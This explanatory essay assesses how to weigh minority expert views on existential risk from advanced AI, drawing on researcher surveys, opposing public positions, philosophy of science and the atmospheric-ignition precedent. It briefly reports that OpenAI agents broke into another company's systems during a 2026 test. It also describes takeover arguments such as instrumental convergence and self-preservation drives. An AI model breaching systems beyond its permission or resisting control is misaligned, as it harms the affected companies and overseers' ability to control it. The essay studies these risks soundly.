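# How much weight to give minority expert views on the long-term outcome of advanced AI

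## What do experts expect from advanced AI, and whose view is in the minority?

AI researchers disagree unusually widely about whether advanced AI will end badly for humanity. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people at nearly every kind of work. The worst outcome under discussion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Some specialists think that outcome is close to certain if development continues on its present course, others think it too improbable to deserve attention, and many fall somewhere in between. Voters and governments trying to form a judgement have to decide how much weight to give experts whose views few of their colleagues share.

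A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It can also be stated as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 99% is odds of 99 to 1. The same rise in percentage points can change the odds by very different amounts. Going from 1% to 10%, or from 90% to 99%, multiplies the odds by eleven, while going from 45% to 54% multiplies them by less than one and a half. People in the field informally call someone's credence in an existential catastrophe caused by AI their "p(doom)". The exact wording of the claim and its time limit vary from speaker to speaker, so two people with the same p(doom) may believe quite different things.

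Pollsters usually report a median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked, or a mean, the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is nearly 26%. One very high answer can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to be skewed in this way, with many low numbers and a few much higher ones, which is why the means below exceed the medians.

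### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest survey took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and the organisers analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people invited by mistake.

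In its general question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Respondents were randomly assigned this question or one of two variants, one limited to catastrophes that come from human inability to control AI and the other to the next hundred years. Across all three versions, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

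In 2023 the median on the general question was 5%. The rise to 10% probably overstates how far opinion moved, because people answer such questions in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents already did so in the 2023 round, depending on the question.

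Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, so the headline shares depend on an assumption about what they think. Without such an assumption, the share of invited researchers who hold a credence of at least 10% could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%. Only evidence about who replies, and why, can narrow that range. Worried people may be more likely to reply, and the 2023 round drew criticism of this general kind, including the *Scientific American* article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks."

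Grace answers the suspicion in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023, when the procedure was nearly the same. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and the organisers paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few can have quit because they saw the word "extinction". Just over 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which roughly caps the share of committed safety researchers in the sample. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little".

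That rules out the idea that safety advocates produced the median. They could still have raised the mean and the share of high answers, because a tenth of the sample can move both. If one respondent in ten answered 50%, those answers alone would add five points to the mean. Known differences in response rates between groups would bias the results in opposite directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the general rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average, but they gave higher medians for catastrophe.

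The wording of the questions is a more serious problem than participation. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone that AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. When respondents were asked instead about the automation of all occupations, the date was 2098, 56 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and according to Portfolio the organisers do not know why the gap is so large. The gap was even larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116, according to the journal version by Korzekwa and his co-authors.

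The catastrophe questions have a similar flaw. In 2023 the median probability of catastrophe through loss of control was 10%, while the median for catastrophe through AI advances of any kind was 5%, even though the second category includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so the medians are inconsistent even though no individual contradicted himself. Grace also discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual format. She doubts that this undermines her medians, since someone who means one in a million would presumably type 0% or 1% rather than 5%. But she accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a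 percent. The low end of the distribution is therefore less precise than the middle.

It is also unclear how much of the 10% concerns extinction. AI Impacts deliberately chose the broader phrase to include any outcome in which humanity no longer shapes its own future, and some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Headlines about "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore go beyond what the respondents said.

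The sample also includes few people from the companies that build the most capable systems, because those companies now publish less at academic conferences. Their absence may have affected the results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. But expecting explosive growth is not the same as expecting catastrophe, so the interviews don't show whether including more laboratory staff would have raised or lowered the AI Impacts median, or by how much.

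The last limitation is that the respondents answered well before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and before laboratory staff issued public warnings that September. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that one of them, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. There is little evidence of how researchers at large reacted. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of them expected a fairly or very good long-term effect on humanity, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity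 within five years. The poll is small and used different questions, so it cannot show whether the AI Impacts median has changed since 2024.

### Other groups and other catastrophes

Four other polls asked different groups related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction-scale risks, polled its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026, as summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial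 Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's earlier answers between rounds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives that study's definition of a catastrophe. The polls' questions differ so much that their results should be reported alongside the definitions they used.

| Who answered | Event and time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
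| Authors at leading AI venues, December 2024 (AI Impacts) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment; no time limit | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years; by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause; before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
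| Nordic researchers, November 2026 (Omni) | AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control; before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |
| Delphi panel, published 2026 (NDTV) | AI causes over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses; within five years, without further safeguards | 10% |

The Delphi figure is the easiest to misread. A million deaths would be terrible, but a catastrophe in the Delphi sense could leave more than 99.9% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people alive. It could even kill no one, since financial losses alone would meet the definition. The claim that "experts put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%" could refer to this event or to the very different one in the AI Impacts survey, because both have been given that number.

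Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute depend strongly on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) by 2050, the same expert panel gave 1% if AI progress is slow, meaning AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if progress is rapid, meaning AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

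These are conditional credences, meaning probabilities of the catastrophe if a certain scenario came true. To get an overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance and counts anything less as slow, the panel's medians for 2100 imply an overall probability of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. With a 75% chance of rapid progress, it would be 8%. So two people could agree on the risk in each scenario and still differ by a factor of two on the overall risk.

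The panel's event is also broader than extinction, since nine-tenths of humanity might survive it, but narrower than an existential catastrophe, since people could permanently lose control of their future without dying in large numbers. The disagreement between the panel and the AI Impacts respondents may therefore be smaller or larger than the difference between their numbers.

The safety leaders' median of 25% is well above the others in the table. Part of the difference comes from the question, which did not mention AI. One respondent put most of the probability on indirect consequences of technological change, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The phrase "permanent disempowerment" was a problem here too. One person gave extinction less than 10% and disempowerment a significant chance, but added that disempowerment need not make the future a bad one. Most of the difference,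 however, surely comes from who was invited. The organisers chose people who work on existential risk, and people seldom take up such work unless they already think the risk is substantial. The organisers gave the same warning about their figures. Answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

In the Nordic poll, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk before 2050 at 60% to 80%, while other respondents called it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Any average or median leaves this group out, although its members hold a definite opinion about the state of the evidence.

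### The positions at the two ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, are the best-known proponents of the most pessimistic view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if any group builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They reason that developers grow these systems through training and cannot choose the goals that training produces. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even somewhat foreign to human ones would seek the energy and matter people depend on, and people could not stop it or try again.

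Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of that conditional. Their credence in the catastrophe itself also depends on whether anyone builds such a system, and both men campaign for an international ban because they believe governments could still prevent it. A person with 95% credence in the conditional and 60% credence that someone will build the system has an overall credence of about 57% in catastrophe by this route. Soares told journalists in September 2026, for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the death of literally everyone was "the most likely outcome", a considerably weaker claim than near-certainty.

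Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, is the most prominent expert at the other end. He has ranked extinction through AI as less likely than extinction by asteroid, and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the fear of dangerously powerful AI was "complete B.S." In his view, the wish to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence. He expects engineers to give future systems objectives and guardrails and to make them safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. According to the Dagens PS column *AI kommer inte döda oss*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further in September 2026 and promised a zero per cent chance of doom. No evidence could ever raise a credence that is literally zero. Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken* reports that Fredrik Heintz, a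 computer scientist at Linköping University, was more guarded that month, calling the threat to humanity low but impossible to rule out.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a different position from LeCun's, though the press often presents them as the same kind of optimist. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity transformed nearly every industry, and they call AI "normal" because they expect its transformation to take decades too, and because they think people can keep control of it throughout. They expect slow change because firms, professions and regulators adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They reject the idea of a superintelligence that escapes all human control as a poor guide to policy, and they recommend making society resilient to many kinds of harm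 over trying to keep powerful AI out of most hands. They give no p(doom), because they think nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to base policy on it, so listing them in a table at 0% or 1% would misreport their view.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in the Scripps News article. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that the predictions of doom are closer to religious argument. She, too, objects to making such a forecast at all, and her objection would apply equally to a confident forecast of safety.

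### Which of these views are minority views?

A minority view is a credence or claim that few members of a stated group hold, and the credence can be unusually low or unusually high. Whether a view counts as a minority view depends first on the threshold used. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024, just over half put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

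The published figures also limit how many respondents can have been nearly certain of catastrophe. Half gave 10% or more, a quarter gave 25% or more, and the mean was 18.2%. Even if everyone else had given the lowest answer those shares allow, at most about 14% of respondents could have answered 90% or higher without pushing the mean above 18.2%. The true share must be well below 14%, because the other respondents did not all give the lowest possible answers. Near-certainty of catastrophe is therefore a minority view among machine-learning researchers.

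No such calculation works at the low end. The 49% who answered below 10% might have meant 5%, 1% or one in a million, and it is hard to tell which because of the doubts about how people express small probabilities. The 2023 survey offers some indirect evidence, since AI Impacts found few confident optimists or pessimists in it. Good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of them still put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes. Of those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59% put at least 5% on extremely good ones. More researchers share LeCun's view than Yudkowsky's, probably many more, but LeCun's degree of confidence is also unusual.

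Whose view is in the minority also depends on the time limit. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and the 10% that NDTV attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped to found the field, are close to the survey's median. But both men were referring to the death of all humans, potentially within about ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment. A researcher could consistently give 10% to the survey's outcome and 1% to the one Hubinger and Hinton described, so the survey does not show that half the field agrees with them.

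Who is in the minority also depends on the group, so calling an opinion "fringe" or "mainstream" is incomplete without naming the group. At the summit in February 2026, a credence of 25% was the middle answer, and none of the answers the organisers published was below 5%. The same 25% would put a person in the most worried quarter or so of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. A credence of 1% would have been an extreme outlier at the summit but unremarkable at a machine-learning conference. Nine of the 59 safety leaders answered 70% or more, which was high for the summit but would be rare at the conference.

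The proportions change again when experts are asked what worries them most. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the Delphi study, where each expert chose three worries for 2025 to 2030, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. Results like these do not contradict the 51% who gave an existential catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance. A researcher can believe that the chance is one in ten, name deepfakes when asked about her worries, and never have worked on existential risk.

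## How does taking a neglected question seriously differ from holding a minority opinion?

Calling for research on AI catastrophe is different from predicting one, though commentators often confuse the two. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, a typical figure among her colleagues, and still hold the unusual opinion that the field is making a mistake by giving the question so little study.

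People debating this mix up three claims: that catastrophe is probable, that it is possible enough to deserve study, and that the field has not studied it. Anyone who says that catastrophe is probable has to defend a chain of events in which developers build systems powerful enough to cause it, something leads those systems or their users to do so, and everyone else fails to stop them. Showing that catastrophe deserves study requires only a mechanism that specialists cannot rule out from what they already know, a large enough loss, and some prospect that research would help. The claim that the field has not studied the question is about researchers rather than AI systems, so the evidence for it is what they have read, published and thought about.

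A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone could believe that catastrophe is nearly certain but see no point in studying it because they think research is hopeless.

A neglected question is one that most of the relevant experts have not examined, so an outsider can learn little from their silence. Suppose a field has 100 specialists, 90 of them have never looked into a certain danger, and 6 of the 10 who have looked think it is serious. A newspaper could truthfully report that 94% of specialists do not endorse the warning, but only four have examined the danger and dismissed it, so the field has not reached a verdict. The six are not a fair sample either, since people who already suspect a danger are the most likely to investigate it.

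Experts' silence about an idea sometimes amounts to a rejection. Physicists do not refute each new design for a perpetual-motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. If AI researchers ignored catastrophe for an equally good reason, they would not need to study it further. But specialists dispute the reasons sceptics usually give, such as that machines have no wish to dominate or that people can always switch them off.

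Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has complained for decades that AI researchers did not ask what would happen if they succeeded. The textbook he published with Peter Norvig in 1995, which became the standard one in the field, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines an advanced alien civilisation emailing humanity that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply. He thinks researchers who say they aim to build machines as intelligent as people should have some idea of what comes next. A reader can agree with that and still think catastrophe far less likely than Russell does. But his account of the field comes from one insider with strong views, and it needs checking against what other researchers know and say.

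### Working on an idea without believing it

Philosophers of science separate the reasons for believing a theory from the reasons for working on it. Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), called these the contexts of acceptance and pursuit. In his account, scientists should accept the theory that currently solves the most, and the most important, problems, but they can reasonably pursue one that solves fewer if it is progressing faster than its rivals. If scientists worked only on theories they accepted, no new theory could get started, because a new theory nearly always explains less than an established one with decades of work behind it. For example, many nineteenth-century chemists used atoms in their research while doubting that atoms existed.

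Laudan's rule does not make every idea worth pursuing. A research programme on AI catastrophe that had solved none of its own problems in twenty years would fail his test, however frightening its subject. On a question that hardly anyone has worked on, the test gives no result, because there is no rate of progress to measure. The main justification for a small first effort is then to find out whether a larger one would make progress.

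Philip Kitcher's "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) is about how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 scientists would have a 60% chance of solving a problem if they all took the most promising approach. If ten of them switch to a less promising approach, those ten have a 20% chance of solving it, and the chance for the remaining 90 falls only to 58%, because the last few people on a crowded project add little. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.42 × 0.80, or about 66%. The community therefore does better with ten people on the less promising approach, even though everyone, including those ten, expects it to fail.

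Kitcher also explained why anyone would volunteer for the unpopular approach. Scientists want credit, and there they would share it with fewer people. In the example, each of the ten can expect 2% of the credit, compared with about 0.6% for each of the 90. Ambition can therefore produce a sensible division of labour even if nobody plans one. This works less well where a field gives no credit for a certain kind of work, which was part of Russell's worry about AI.

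Kitcher's model concerns rival routes to one goal, whereas the complaint about AI is that researchers neglected a whole problem, so the model fits only loosely. It still shows why a researcher's choice of topic is weak evidence of what she believes. She may study AI takeover while thinking it improbable, or spend her career on image recognition while being privately alarmed about takeover.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they disagree. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. These are reasons to listen and reply to dissenters, but they do not make the dissenters more likely to be right. They apply equally to a lone optimist among safety researchers and a lone pessimist at a machine-learning conference.

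### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists once faced a question about the end of the world that they could answer: whether an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller, later known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, warned colleagues of this possibility at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, put the probability very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the matter to Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, and they concluded that only further experiments could rule it out. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

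When the project tested the first bomb in July 1945, the physicists had a strong theoretical argument, but nobody had measured the quantity that mattered most, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a classified report a year after the test.

They compared how fast nuclear reactions would release energy in air heated by an explosion with how fast that air would lose it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, but in hot air they move fast, and if they collide hard enough they can react and release energy. The air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and give it off as X-rays that escape. The reaction can sustain itself and spread only if, at some temperature, it produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

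Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the value that made ignition easier whenever they were unsure of a quantity. They assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic one they thought likely. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, where nitrogen fusion is very unlikely.

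The calculation settled the question for the mechanism Teller had proposed, so far as the theory was right. The three physicists could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. The calculation did not address nuclear war, which was a far more likely way for the bomb to cause a catastrophe.

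Later work closed most of the gaps. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen, and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

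Teller was right to ask whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, even though the answer was no. A researcher who had spent 1942 on the question would have done useful work without believing that the atmosphere would burn. The later measurements mattered too, because by then most of the remaining doubt was about possible mistakes in the calculation. Weapons physicists did make such mistakes. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

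The question of AI catastrophe is much harder to settle. Teller's fear involved one clearly described mechanism, and the physics was already fairly well understood, so three people could settle most of it in a short report. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, several of which depend on how companies and governments behave, and there is no equation for the balance between a system's abilities and people's control over it. Research can rule out some of these routes and make others less likely, but a single calculation is unlikely to settle the whole question.

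### Have AI researchers examined the question?

When a field has examined a question, its literature should contain rebuttals that address the argument itself. The question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere easily meets this test. Bethe explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946 why air and water would not explode, and did so again in 1976 after another scientist revived the fear. Specialists should also know the argument, including those who reject it. Their answers should not change much when someone rewords the question, although new evidence may change them.

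The evidence on whether AI catastrophe is a neglected question is mixed. Published rebuttals exist, including a serious essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. But survey answers are inconsistent: AI Impacts obtained a higher median estimate for loss of control than for the broader category that contains it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on experts' familiarity with the arguments. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of those who gave their occupation, about two-thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

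Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because those help with almost any goal. This idea is central to most arguments for AI catastrophe. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. A third knew at most the name of the "AI alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

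These results partly support Russell's complaint. Many people who build AI systems did not know the term "instrumental convergence", so they could not have weighed this standard argument for catastrophe under its usual name. But they may know the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Specialists can also be unfamiliar with terms from their own subject, as 43% were with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning.

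Field also found that the people least familiar with safety terms were the least concerned, and he suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the link he measured is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that 5% may come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their jobs and were far more worried than everyone else.

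The direction of cause is also unclear. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may read more about it. In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: a passage by Russell on the dangers of AI, two other warnings about technology, and a news article that did not mention existential risk. He asked for their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, but it is weak. About 20 people read each text, for less than five minutes, and an opinion formed over a career may take more than that to change.

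Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry about AI, but this may not mean that the field has considered the danger and set it aside. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to nearly 100,000 researchers who had published on AI, with 4,260 responses analysed. The team at University College London sorted by hand the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate.

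The survey question measured priorities, so the 3.4% figure cannot show whether the field has examined the danger. People can leave out a danger because they have never thought about it or because they examined it carefully and found it remote.

The figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. Worries about alignment and control made up another 4.0% of answers, and worries about human disempowerment 1.0%. Adding existential risk brings the total to at most 8.4%, since some answers fell into more than one category. Although Karanam did most of the sorting and thinks that the headlines exaggerate the concern, she writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. Even 8.4% is a small minority, so the survey does show that loss of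 control was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024.

In the survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across the board) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who rejected that view. The doubters were more likely to name hype, at 10% against 2%. Some researchers therefore probably did not mention catastrophe because they had considered whether such systems will ever exist and doubted it, and not simply because they had failed to think about the risk.

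### When is a study worth its cost?

The case for studying an improbable catastrophe usually rests on expected value. Suppose a study costs $50 million and has a 20% chance of finding a way to halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. If p is the credence in that loss, the study's expected benefit is p × 0.20 × 0.5 × $100 trillion, or p × $10 trillion. This exceeds the study's cost if p is above 5 in a million.

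For someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance, the expected benefit is $100 billion, 2,000 times the cost. On these numbers, most of the disagreement among experts doesn't affect whether the study should go ahead. LeCun's disagreement might, because someone who thinks extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid could well put the chance of catastrophe below the break-even point of 5 in a million.

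The result depends heavily on the assumption that research would work. If the study had only a 0.1% chance of finding anything, and the measure cut the risk by 1% instead of half, the break-even credence would rise ten-thousandfold, to 5%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the measure. At $1 trillion, the measure would be worth using only at credences above 2%, so a credence that easily justifies a study may not justify acting on the result.

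A more troubling objection is that the same calculation would justify studying almost anything. Anyone can invent a disaster, attach a loss of $100 trillion to it and insist that its probability is above 5 in a million. Nobody can refute that by intuition, because people have no feel for the difference between five in a million and five in a billion. Ten thousand such proposals would cost $500 billion, so a funder needs a filter. The natural one is to require a specific mechanism that people with relevant knowledge have tried and failed to rule out with little work. When members of the public feared that a new collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the Earth, a short review by physicists in 1999 was enough to dismiss the fear without a research programme. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays had been causing comparable collisions for billions of years without harm.

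AI catastrophe passes this test more easily than most fears. The mechanism is specific enough to argue about, and some of the people who raise it helped to invent the technology. Quick dismissals have not won general agreement either; only 35% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that "we can always turn it off". This is enough to justify studying the risk, but not to show that we should consider it highly probable.

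This research also requires skilled people as well as money. Few people can do it well, and each of them could be working on something else, such as fraud or discrimination by systems already in use. O'Donovan and colleagues would prefer policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public. The first people to work on a neglected question usually learn the most, and the thousandth adds much less, so the argument from neglect weakens as a field grows. Once advocates of more work can no longer argue that nobody has tried, they have to show that the extra research would achieve something.

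Some dissent does damage even when answering it costs little money. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015, with climate science as their main example, that dissent can hold back the growth of knowledge. Scientists who face constant bad-faith objections spend their time replying, and some avoid certain topics or soften their conclusions to escape attack. They argued that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks the field's accepted standards; the research puts avoiding losses to producers, such as the cost of unnecessary regulation, ahead of avoiding harm to the public; and the producers and the public are largely different people.

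For AI, these conditions describe one kind of optimist better than any pessimist. Shoddy research that a company funded, and that dismissed a serious danger from the company's own products, could meet all four. A pessimist who demands a halt to AI development does not meet the third, because he is asking producers to bear a loss. Pessimists can still waste other people's time with careless arguments, but Biddle and Leuschner's account does not cover that. The condition about standards is also hard to apply, because AI researchers have few agreed standards for work on outcomes that have never happened. Other philosophers, including Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, doubt that anyone can identify harmful dissent reliably enough to act on it. A rule that allowed the majority to label its critics harmful would be dangerous on a question that the majority has barely examined.

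### How "worth studying" turns into "probable"

The size of the literature on a danger reflects the importance of the question and the money available, and is very weak evidence about the answer. Researchers start studying the danger because the question is open and the stakes are high, and both would be true at a credence of 1%. They publish papers, hold workshops and train students, and eventually an outsider sees a field with hundreds of experts and concludes that so many clever people would not be working on something improbable. The outsider has moved, without noticing, from the claim that the danger deserves study to the claim that it is likely.

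Public statements also make it easy to confuse taking a risk seriously with thinking it likely. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is about priorities, and a person could sign it whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or 50%, so the signatures don't show that experts expect extinction.

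In Field's survey, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than people say. Quoting only one of the figures would make these respondents look either pessimistic or dismissive.

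Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, concluding that nobody should work on a question because nobody has shown that the outcome is probable. If Teller's colleagues had refused to do the calculation because ignition seemed unlikely, they would have made this mistake and been left with a guess instead of a well-founded opinion.

### Is the question still neglected in 2026?

Russell's complaint was much fairer in 1995 than it is now. Laboratories employ people to work on loss of control, and conferences hold sessions on subjects that most researchers once treated as science fiction. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentions a 2026 workshop on self-improving AI systems at one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for that study, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent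 risks from AI. That proportion can't be generalized to the whole field, because the interviewers invited 182 people and found the 25 who agreed through papers and workshops on related topics, personal contacts, and recommendations from earlier participants. But the interviews do show that by late 2025 a number of researchers at leading companies and universities had thought about the question in some detail.

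It is less clear whether the wider field has taken the question seriously. Both Field's survey and the one from University College London predate the events of 2026, and no comparable survey has since measured how well researchers know the arguments. In Field's sample, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, so the subject is not wholly unexamined, but a majority opinion cannot be assumed to come from study. The more specialised the concept, the fewer people knew it. The general possibility of catastrophe is therefore no longer a neglected question, but most AI researchers have probably not examined the particular arguments that would justify a high or low credence in it.

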